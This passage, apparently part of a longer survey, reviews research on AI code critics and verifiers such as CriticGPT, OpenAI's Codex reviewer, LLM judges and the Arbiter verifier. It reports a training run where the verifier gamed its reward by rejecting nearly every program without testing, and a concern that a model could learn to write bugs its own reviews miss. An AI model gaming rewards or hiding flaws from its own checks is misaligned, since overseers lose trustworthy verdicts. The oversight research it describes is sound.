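The students had to find every bug themselves, and they accepted between 30% and 48% of the wrong programs. A language model can help a reviewer look for bugs by reading the program and writing a critique, which is a list of comments on what looks wrong. The reviewer then decides which comments to believe. The model can miss bugs or raise false alarms, and much of the research on these models has gone into balancing the two errors.

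### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with RLHF, using ratings from paid contractors. By 2024, the company expected that even experienced raters would soon be unable to judge ChatGPT's answers reliably. In response, it trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

The training required programs with known bugs. Contractors took answers that ChatGPT had written, mostly short pieces of Python, edited a subtle bug into each, and described the bug as if they had just caught it in a review. In one example, the original program made n separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to make a single list with n references to it. The altered program still returns what looks like n empty lists, but adding an item to one would add it to all of them.

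The contractors could use an existing critic while they worked, and they were supposed to keep a bug only if this critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce the rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler.

The contractors then compared four critiques of each altered program, three by models and one based on their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

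- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any other severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, or a problem that doesn't exist?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

OpenAI then trained the critic with RLHF, using a second model to predict the contractors' overall ratings.

A critic trained this way could learn to impress its raters without finding more bugs. The inserted bugs partly guard against this, because the rater knows at least one bug that a good critique must mention. Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique caught a particular bug than about whether it contained a nitpick or a false alarm. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did far worse in automated tests.

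### Choosing how many problems to report

Longer critiques are more likely to mention the real bug, but also to include false alarms. McAleese and colleagues wanted to adjust this balance without retraining the critic, so they added a search that runs each time the critic reviews a program.

The search makes the critic start by quoting a piece of the program, which forces it to comment on something. The critic writes four versions, and the model that predicts ratings picks the best two. The critic then continues each of these in four ways, each starting with a new quotation. The selection and continuation repeat until four rounds have produced 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search adds a fixed bonus for each quoted passage to a critique's predicted rating, and chooses the critique with the highest total.

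Suppose a critique with two comments has a predicted rating of 1.0, and one with five comments has 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique scores higher. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one scores higher. In most of the published tests, the bonus produced about four comments per critique. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help raters most.

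A single critique often mixed useful comments with poor ones. For example, one program was supposed to open only files inside a directory called /safedir, so it checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly noted that files in a directory with a similar name, such as /safedir-old, would also pass the check, which is a real security hole. In the same critique, it criticised the program for opening files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else.

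### Inserted bugs and naturally occurring ones

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on programs with bugs inserted by contractors and on ordinary ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear mistake. The mistakes in the ChatGPT answers occurred naturally, so they are more like the errors a model makes in use. But a person had already spotted every one of them, so the test leaves out natural bugs that people tend to miss. The inserted bugs were harder to find and, on average, more severe.

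On the inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run it. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower score mainly to their shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

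CriticGPT's lead was smaller on the naturally occurring bugs:

| Who wrote the critique | Preferred to an unaided person's critique | Severe problems covered | False alarms and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | More | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | 60.4% | More | In between |

The published margins of error are narrow because they use 69% confidence intervals. The usual 95% interval for the first percentage would run from about 58% to 67%. Critiques by CriticGPT and by the teams were therefore both better than those by people alone, but the difference between 62.8% and 60.4% could easily be due to chance.

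In the teams, the contractor started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own, which explains why the teams raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone but didn't cover more of the severe problems.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that much in only 6% of cases. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged.

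### A better critique and the right verdict

Preference ratings show which of two critiques people think is better, but not whether reading it would lead a reviewer to the right verdict on the program. Both critiques might lead the reviewer to reject the program, or both might miss the bug. All the programs in the two test sets also had known bugs, and the raters saw descriptions of them. A supervisor has a mixture of correct and incorrect programs and no such descriptions. A false alarm in these tests only lowered a critique's rating, but in practice it could cause a reviewer to reject a correct program.

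McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment with contest problems that comes closer to a supervisor's decision. They sampled many ChatGPT programs for hard problems similar to those in CodeContests, until they had pairs in which one program passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which program was correct, without running either. Some also saw a model's critique of both programs, but the critiques made no significant difference.

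McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they sampled many programs to find each pair but only one critique of each program. They also used an early critic without the search described above. A stronger critic might well do better, but the 63% preference is weak evidence of a benefit on contest programs, because the only direct test on them found no clear benefit.

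A model's verdict can also conflict with its comments. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to give a yes-or-no answer on whether someone had inserted a bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Claude 5.5 models, which had to accept or reject patches that looked right but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the patch worked but passed it anyway. In another 106, it passed the patch without raising any concern. A supervisor who reads only the verdict would miss the concerns raised in those 163 reviews.

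The same study analysed 27 reviews that rejected correct patches. In 24 of them, the reviewer had found a real defect. Usually the official fix had the same defect, and sometimes the defect was unrelated to what the patch was meant to repair. Only one review reported a defect that did not occur, and two could not be settled. Some of these rejections were therefore arguably better judgements than the official verdict.

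### OpenAI's reviewer for everyday software

CriticGPT read a question and a short answer, but professional programmers work on projects with thousands of files. They propose each change as a pull request, which others can examine before it is merged into the main version. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models and now runs on every pull request inside the company. All the paper's figures are OpenAI's own.

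This reviewer can open any file in the project and run code. Most earlier reviewers were given only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. Suppose a pull request makes a function return zero where it used to stop with an error. The new code may look fine, but another file may depend on the error to catch bad data. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole project and let it run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved the results again.

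Even with this extra information, the developers had to choose between reporting more bugs and raising fewer false alarms. They chose fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore or switch off a tool that wastes their time. In their view, a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

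Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment about it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the comment has probability p of being correct, it saves 60p − 10 − 20(1 − p) minutes on average, which is positive only if p is above 37.5%. If the bug would take ten hours to fix, a probability of 5% is enough. A comment about a misspelling that would never take up anyone's time isn't worth making, even if it is certainly right.

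A reviewer that reports only likely bugs will leave more incorrect programs without comment. This does no harm if people treat its comments as extra information. But if they treat a lack of comments as approval, they will accept those incorrect programs, and the setting that makes the tool more pleasant to use will also make it a weaker check. Trębacz and colleagues let users give written instructions to adjust how readily the tool reports bugs, so a team could ask for more warnings on critical code.

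The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Inside OpenAI, when the reviewer leaves a comment, the author makes a change in 52.7% of cases. These shares suggest that many comments are useful, but they don't measure how many are correct, because an author may follow bad advice or ignore good advice, and often has Codex make the change. They also give no information about bugs in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comment.

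OpenAI tested for missed bugs using only bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test can't include bugs that both versions overlook. When OpenAI gave the reviewer less compute, the reviewer's performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said some people had already started to do this. The reviewer's comments are also hard to check. Even experienced engineers hired to evaluate them struggled to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code was right. Trębacz had several times dismissed a comment on familiar code, then found after an hour's work that it was correct.

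The same model also writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the same problems in both roles. Trębacz warned that it could learn to write code with problems that its own reviews don't catch. OpenAI checks for this by comparing how often the reviewer's findings are useful on code by Codex and on code by people. So far OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledges that the two kinds of pull request may differ.

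### More code than people can review

Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI now need a later bug fix, which they take as a sign that the reviewer is working. A study of another company shows why such signs are hard to interpret.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

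| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

About half of all pull requests received only a silent approval from a person, both before and after the change. The merge rate fell slightly, though He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat. It is a weak measure of quality, because more lenient reviews also raise it.

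The revert rate looks more informative. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because something went wrong. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end of the study than at its start. If the company had been merging much worse code, one might expect that share to rise.

A revert happens only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a change, and decides to undo that change rather than repair it. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 pull requests contain a serious bug, and developers notice and revert 20 of them. The revert rate is 2%. Later the company merges 2,000 pull requests, of which 200 contain a serious bug. Developers have less time to check each one, so they notice and revert only 40. The revert rate is still 2%, but the proportion of pull requests with a serious bug has doubled from 5% to 10%, and the number of buggy pull requests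 left in place has risen from 30 to 160.

As with hacks in a contest, the lack of a revert is good evidence of correctness only if somebody has looked hard for faults, and here people were looking less. Rapid growth in the number of changes can also keep the revert rate down, because this month's reverts often undo changes from last month, when there were fewer changes.

He and colleagues raise several of these problems themselves. They estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Pull requests that fix bugs rose 2.6-fold, but these may include repairs to faults that were years old. Developers were especially likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging AI-written code, but they were just as disproportionately likely to open a new feature. The study could not show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. Their conclusion that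 quality didn't suddenly collapse seems fair, and they don't claim to have ruled out a slower decline.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 other organisations, most of them AI developers. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests that used AI than of other pull requests, with a median difference of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests that used AI as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The figure for other pull requests was 46%, so reviewers were paying less attention to all code.

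In open-source projects, by contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written pull requests merged without any review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. But a record of a review doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code, as the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company illustrate.

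### Bugs that model reviewers miss

Measuring missed bugs directly requires code with confirmed bugs. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects that each introduced a bug people later fixed. A human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge in about half of them, and in the rest the bug was merged. The models reviewed each pull request without being told that it contained a bug, and three other models judged whether any of their comments described the bug. Most of the research team worked at Microsoft, which sells code-review tools and is a major shareholder in OpenAI, so the study is not fully independent.

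The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, ranked its comments by severity. Its results depended on how far down the list a person was willing to read:

| Comments read | Bugs that people had caught | Bugs that people had missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 68.6% |

A person who reads five comments would learn of 71.9% of the bugs overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the first group of bugs and 49.0% of the second in its top five comments. The models are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found only 47.7% overall. On 800 more pull requests from private company projects, where a reviewer more often needs to know the rest of the project, results dropped by up to 25.5%.

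The benchmark has one known bug per pull request and doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments on each pull request, and those that didn't identify the known bug may have described real problems or imaginary ones.

Yang and colleagues also estimate that people and the best model would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They calculated this by adding the half of the bugs that people had caught in the past to the 64.2% of the other half that the model found, and did not test people and the model working together. The estimate assumes that people would review as carefully with a model's help as without it, and would believe every correct comment. The growing number of silent approvals makes the first assumption doubtful.

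The models had usually opened the files containing the bugs they missed. The leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but they correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and only about 8% of their actions ran code. In one case, all the models approved a faulty condition because they accepted the author's claim, made in a code comment and in the pull request description, that it worked as intended.

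Results also vary widely between benchmarks. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which uses 584 pull requests based on SWE-bench, found that the strongest systems detected only about a third of the known bugs, while Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. The two benchmarks use different bugs and systems, so neither gives a general rate for missed bugs.

Testing reviewers on inserted bugs can make them look far better than they are in practice. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scored five models with F1, which combines the share of known problems found with the share of reports that match a known problem. The score was 0.847 on artificial examples and 0.066 on real pull requests. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because the list of known problems in a real pull request is never complete, so a correct comment about an unlisted problem can count as a false alarm. *Studying Quality Improvements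 Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements human reviewers had suggested, but about 40% of the additional problems it raised were meaningful.

Few studies measure what happens when a person reviews code with a model's help. Yang and colleagues cite one controlled study in which expert developers given model-written reviews found more minor problems, but no more of the severe ones. The developers didn't finish faster or feel more confident in their reviews.

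## Models that judge a program and must show a failing input

Trębacz found that a model's comment on code can take an hour to check. A failing input is easier to check because anyone can run the program on it. Deng and colleagues trained a model to supply such inputs along with its verdicts. Most model judges give only an opinion, and several studies have measured how reliable those opinions are.

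### Judges that only give an opinion

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models to choose between two programs that another model had written for the same contest problem. One program passed every test and the other failed at least one. The judges could not run any code. They saw each of the 2,103 pairs twice, once in each order, and guessing would score 50%.

The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 82.0% of the time. Models that answered without extended reasoning all scored below 60%. On the hardest pairs Gemini's accuracy fell to 62.2%, partly because the benchmark counts a pair as hard if strong judges often got it wrong. Changing the order of the two programs shifted a model's accuracy by up to 14%.

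A supervisor usually has one program and must judge whether it works, which is harder than choosing between two when exactly one is correct. Jiang and colleagues tested something closer to this by having ten models score each program separately from 1 to 5. The correct and incorrect programs in a pair got the same score about half the time. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs, lower in 7.6%, and the same in the rest.

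The judges also did worse on programs written by stronger models. Given only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right program in 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 73% of the pairs it had written itself. This may be because a strong model's mistakes tend to be on harder problems.

Training helps with this kind of judging. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. Guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded 88% of the time when the wrong programs passed at most half the tests, and 67% of the time when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests. A version trained with a quarter of the reasoning allowance scored 73% and 55% in the same two cases.

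In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge single functions from ordinary software. The best, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the incorrect Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. These models are old, but the study also tested whether a judge favours code written by models.

To measure how much a judge overrated or underrated code, Crupi and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection, and each test result as 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. They then subtracted the test result from the verdict and averaged the differences, so a positive average means that the judge overrated the code. GPT-4-turbo's averages were between 0.19 and 0.41 for Java functions written by the various models, and −0.47 for functions written by people.

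The contrast is partly due to the different pass rates of the two groups. The human functions were the benchmark's own reference solutions and all passed the tests, so a judge could err only by underrating them. A judge that decided by coin toss would score −0.5 on these functions. The published figures imply that about 32% of the model-written functions passed, so the same judge would score about +0.18 on them.

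There does seem to be some real difference, since the same figures imply that GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the correct functions written by people and only about 19% of the correct ones written by models. This comparison is also imperfect, because the human functions covered every problem, while the models' correct functions covered only those a model could solve.

GPT-4-turbo's judgments were also unstable. Crupi and colleagues took correct functions that it had accepted and rewrote them without changing the functions' behavior, for example by renaming a variable. The model then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

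### Newer judges on contest programs

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as judges of programs from a contest at the University of Aizu in Japan. Fifteen people attempted 13 unpublished problems using any AI tools they liked. The official judge accepted 158 of their 517 submissions (30.6%). Four models then estimated the probability that each submission had been accepted, given the problem, the program and, where the logs allowed, part of the participant's conversation with the AI tools.

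| Judge | AUROC | Calibration error | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.92 | 0.06 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.30 | About 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 3 |

An AUROC of 0.92 is better than any of the results described earlier for models judging their own code. However, DeepSeek took about 45 times as long as GPT-5.2, presumably because it reasoned at greater length, so the ranking may reflect differences in effort more than differences between the models.

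The stated probabilities were sometimes far too high. When Claude or Gemini gave a program more than an 85% chance of being correct, the official judge had accepted it only 40% to 50% of the time. Gemini gave 181 programs a probability of exactly 100%, more than the total number of correct programs.

Amin and colleagues also found that an earlier version of their study had given the judges only the problem's identifier, not its text. Adding the text raised AUROC by 0.13 to 0.30. The judges had returned well-formed probabilities even without the text, so the format of their answers did not reveal that it was missing.

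In a further test, Amin and colleagues altered copies of accepted programs, inserting a single bug in some and making a harmless edit, such as an added comment, in others. Claude was no better than Gemini on the real submissions, but it was better at telling the bugs from the harmless edits. It marked down 1 of 129 harmless edits, compared with 27 of 180 for DeepSeek, the most accurate judge on real submissions. Accuracy on real submissions therefore doesn't show how a judge will react to a small change, which is often what a supervisor has to approve.

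None of these judges had to support its opinion with anything that another person could check.

### A verdict, a diagnosis and an input

Deng and colleagues set a stricter task. The judging model, which they call a verifier, receives only the problem statement and the program's source code. It can write and run its own tests in an isolated workspace, but it has no access to the official tests, a reference solution, the validator or the checker. It finishes by submitting three things:

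- a verdict, which is either "accepted" or a type of failure such as "wrong answer"
- a diagnosis in ordinary language
- a short Python program, the generator, that prints one input on which the program should fail.

For the greedy coin program, a good answer would include the verdict "wrong answer", a diagnosis explaining that 3 + 3 uses fewer coins than 4 + 1 + 1, and a generator that prints the amount 6. For the cow program described earlier, a three-line Python generator can print all 200,000 identical cows.

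A separate system then runs the generator and tests the resulting input as it would test a hack, with a validator, a trusted solution and a checker. The system never returns the result to the verifier, so the verifier can't keep submitting inputs until one works.

This process does not score the diagnosis itself. Deng and colleagues treat a working counterexample as a sign that the diagnosis is right, and they tested this assumption in the audit of 400 diagnoses described earlier. Among diagnoses that came with a counterexample for a program that compiled, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the incorrect or empty ones. A working counterexample is therefore useful but imperfect evidence, because a model can find an input that breaks a program and still be wrong about the cause.

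### The programs to be judged

A test of this kind needs both correct and incorrect programs. USACO-Judge, Deng and colleagues' benchmark of 39 problems from the 2026 USACO contests, has 900 programs by five models and five human programmers, two-thirds of them incorrect. On the 21 harder problems, a fifth of the incorrect programs had scored at least 80 points out of 100, so they failed only a few of the official tests. USACO doesn't publish its validators, so experienced competitive programmers wrote one for each problem.

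There are two incorrect programs for every correct one, so a verifier that rejected every program would give the right verdict on 66.7% of them.

They also used UOJ-Bench, which contains real submissions to the Universal Online Judge website. Its easy part has 479 programs that failed the site's standard tests, and its hard part has 1,046 that passed those tests before a community member found a hack. Every program in both parts is faulty, so a verifier that rejected everything would get every verdict right. UOJ-Bench can therefore show whether a verifier finds counterexamples, but not whether it recognizes a correct program.

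### Rewarding evidence instead of verdicts

Deng and colleagues built Arbiter from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 20,000 programs written by models. The official judge had accepted 15% of these programs.

The obvious reward is one point for every correct verdict. In a trial run with this reward, the model's score on the training programs rose steadily, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model also largely stopped testing, as its average number of tool uses fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. Since 85% of the training programs were incorrect, a model that rejected all of them without testing them would have earned 85% of the available reward.

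The final design gives very little for a correct rejection and a lot for a working counterexample:

| Result when the program is incorrect | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier rejects it | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The program fails on the input | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| The verdict names the right type of failure | 0.05 | 1.00 |

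Suppose the verifier rejects the greedy coin program. If its generator prints 0, the total reward is 0.10, because the problem only allows amounts of at least 1. If it prints 7, the total is 0.20, because the input is legal but the greedy program pays 7 correctly. If it prints 6, the total is at least 0.95. The smaller rewards give the model something to learn from before it can find real counterexamples.

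The verifier earns 1.00 for accepting a program that the official judge also accepted. It earns an extra 0.10 for finding an input that breaks a program that passed the official tests, which removes any incentive to accept the program despite that input.

The verifier doesn't have to give evidence when it accepts a program, since a correct program has no counterexample. This lets it guess. Suppose it has searched for a counterexample and found none. Accepting the program scores 1.00 if the program is correct, and rejecting it with a legal input that doesn't make it fail scores 0.20 if the program is incorrect. Accepting therefore has the higher expected score whenever the program has more than about a one-in-six chance of being correct.

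Deng and colleagues tried deducting 0.5 for each false acceptance, which raises that break-even point to about 41%. They compared the two versions partway through training. On the harder USACO problems, the deduction raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 77.8% to 81.0%, but it lowered the share of correct programs that were accepted from 76.7% to 62.9%. These figures imply that the false acceptance rate fell from about 11% to 7%. Deng and colleagues left the deduction out of the final version, but someone who cared more about keeping faulty programs out could reasonably include it.

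Training also made the model's reasoning longer. In one run, the share of reviews that ended without a result, nearly always because time ran out, rose from 13.6% to 26.6% in 50 training steps. To counter this, Deng and colleagues subtracted 0.6 from the reward of a successful review if it was among the longest for that program and enough other reviews had done equally well. When this penalty was always on, the model eventually became too brief and tested less, and its success with counterexamples fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. They therefore switched the penalty on and off during training.

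### How often the judges found a failing input

Training raised the share of incorrect programs for which the model could find a failing input from 40.61% to 62.67% across both benchmarks combined. Its verdict accuracy on USACO-Judge rose from 71.41% to 87.41%. A verifier that rejects every program would score only about five percentage points below the starting accuracy.

The table compares Arbiter with its untrained base model and some of the other tested models. Each "broken" percentage is the share of incorrect programs for which the model supplied a working counterexample. On UOJ-Bench, every rejection is a correct verdict.

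| Judge | UOJ-Bench easy: rejected | UOJ-Bench easy: broken | UOJ-Bench hard: broken | USACO-Judge hard: right verdict | USACO-Judge hard: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no tools | 86.85% | 16.70% | 10.85% | 64.55% | 21.65% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with tools | 71.82% | 41.34% | 31.47% | 65.34% | 45.88% |
| Arbiter, with tools | 87.61% | 61.48% | 50.66% | 84.50% | 79.38% |
| GLM-5.2, no tools | 80.17% | 65.34% | 57.33% | 80.63% | 79.03% |
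| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 84.97% | 77.04% | 67.06% | 82.38% | 87.61% |
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 91.86% | 78.71% | 77.01% | 90.79% | 91.97% |

GPT-5.5 did best overall, breaking 81.51% of the incorrect programs, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 75.69%. Neither could run code. GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, did slightly better than Arbiter, with 66.29%. But Arbiter is cheaper than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Deng and colleagues estimate that the text it generates for one review costs less than half a cent, compared with 29 cents for GPT-5.5 and $1.13 for Claude Opus 4.8.

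On the hard part of UOJ-Bench, GPT-5.5 found failing inputs for 77% of the programs, all of which had passed the site's standard tests. Finding those bugs had originally taken a community of human contestants. Arbiter found failing inputs for about half of the programs, so many faulty programs would still pass both the standard tests and a review by Arbiter.

The first row of the table shows why a verdict alone is weak evidence. Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected 86.85% of the faulty programs in the easy part of UOJ-Bench, almost as many as Arbiter, but found a failing input for only 16.70% of them. Badly formed inputs explain little of this gap. More than 90% of the inputs its generators produced were legal, but fewer than a quarter of those made the program fail.

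The model's high rejection rate reflects a tendency to reject most programs, correct or not. On the harder USACO problems, it accepted only 24.58% of the correct programs. UOJ-Bench contains no correct programs, so its scores don't penalize this tendency.

Giving the model tools lowered its rejection rate on the easy UOJ-Bench programs from 86.85% to 71.82%, but more than doubled the share for which it found a failing input. Judged by its verdicts alone, the model would have seemed a worse judge with tools.

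### Rejections with and without proof

The table below gives rough outcomes for the 630 programs for the harder USACO problems, calculated from the published precision and acceptance rates. The last row includes a few reviews that ended without a verdict.

| Outcome | Arbiter: correct programs | Arbiter: incorrect programs | GPT-5.5: correct programs | GPT-5.5: incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
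| Accepted | 141 | 28 | 169 | 16 |
| Failing input confirmed | 0 | 333 | 0 | 386 |
| Not accepted, no failing input confirmed | 69 | 59 | 41 | 18 |

Arbiter's false acceptance rate on these programs was therefore about 7%, and its false rejection rate about 33%. For GPT-5.5, the rates were about 4% and 20%. A supervisor who relied on the verdict alone would reject a fifth to a third of the correct programs.

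The supervisor can avoid most of that loss by running the counterexamples. A rejection with a confirmed failing input is certain to be right, provided the validator and the trusted solution are sound. Without one, a rejection is very weak evidence that the program is wrong, since more than half of the programs in Arbiter's last row and about 70% of those in GPT-5.5's were correct. The better the model is at finding failing inputs, the more strongly its failure to find one suggests that the program is correct.

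The supervisor still needs some way to confirm the failure. The experiment had a validator and a trusted solution for every problem, but a person checking a program for a new problem may have neither. If the input is smaller than one kilobyte, a person can often read it and work out the right answer by hand or with a slow exhaustive search. Between 66% and 89% of Arbiter's legal inputs were that small, depending on the set of programs.

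Correct diagnoses also help. Of the 163 diagnoses in the audit that identified a real bug, 82.2% pointed to the part of the code that caused it, and 54.0% also described a fix.

### Two refutations of the official verdict

Arbiter sometimes found inputs that made programs fail even though they had earned full marks on the official USACO tests. Two of these programs were described earlier: the one with an unnecessary loop over identical cows and the one that treated zero as "no minimum recorded". The records of Arbiter's work show how it found the faults.

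With the cow program, Arbiter first worked out what the problem required and wrote a simple solver to compare against. It ran 2,000 small random cases and found no wrong answers, because the program's answers were right. It then examined the running time, found the extra loop, and wrote an input with all the cows in one group to make the program exceed the time limit. It also checked on a small case that the answer should be zero, since identical cows always tie.

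Arbiter found the fault in the other program while reading the code. It built the smallest example, a one-element array whose minimum had to be zero. The program printed −1, meaning that no such array existed, although an array containing a single zero was a valid answer. Arbiter confirmed that the input was legal before submitting it. Both counterexamples came from reading the code, as one would expect from Dijkstra's argument about his multiplier.

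Arbiter's evidence is weaker when it accepts a program than when it rejects one with a failing input. One USACO problem asks for the largest total in any square window of a grid as the numbers in the grid increase. Arbiter compared a program for this problem with a simple solver on 100,000 random cases, calculated that the worst case needed fewer than 19 million steps, and timed a large case at 0.088 seconds. It then accepted the program, which had full official marks. The check was careful, but finding no counterexample does not prove that the program is correct.

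### Choosing among programs and repairing them

A model can write many programs for a problem and submit only the one that a verifier rates highest. Deng and colleagues had an older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, write 64 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench and in the harder OJBench. They then had Arbiter review every program eight times and, for each problem, chose the one it accepted most often.

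| Method of choosing | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 66.2% | 28.9% |
| Arbiter, one review each | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| Arbiter, eight reviews each | 84.6% | 46.3% |
| A perfect judge | 86.3% | 50.0% |

The perfect judge scores below 100% because some problems had no correct program among the 64. Arbiter saw no hidden tests but still recovered most of what was available. Across these experiments, it accepted 3.6% of the incorrect programs written by this model and 6.3% of those written by a larger one.

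A verifier can also guide repairs. In another experiment, two models revised faulty programs for the USACO problems up to eight times, with either Arbiter's feedback, the official verdict and score, or no feedback. The figures below are average scores out of 100 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the 12 hardest problems.

| Feedback | One official submission | Eight official submissions |
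|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 | 28.5 |
| Official verdict and score | 20.5 | 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and counterexample | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 32.8 | 39.1 |

The programs initially scored 12.8 points. For a single submission, the fairest comparison is with no feedback, because without feedback the model could revise its program eight times before submitting, whereas with official feedback it submitted its first revision. Compared with no feedback, Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis added 11 points.

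In this experiment, a diagnosis helped the model repair the program more than a counterexample did, and giving both brought no consistent further gain. The model had to accept the diagnosis without proof, whereas a sceptical supervisor would be persuaded by a counterexample.

Repeated review gives Arbiter more chances to accept a faulty program. During these repairs, it accepted 9.7% of the incorrect programs by GPT-OSS-120B. If its errors were independent, it would have a 56% chance of accepting at least one of eight faulty versions in a row, and the process stops at the first acceptance when only one submission is allowed. The rate was 2.7% for the other model in the experiment, so the risk depends heavily on which model writes the programs.

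### The IOI 2026 case study

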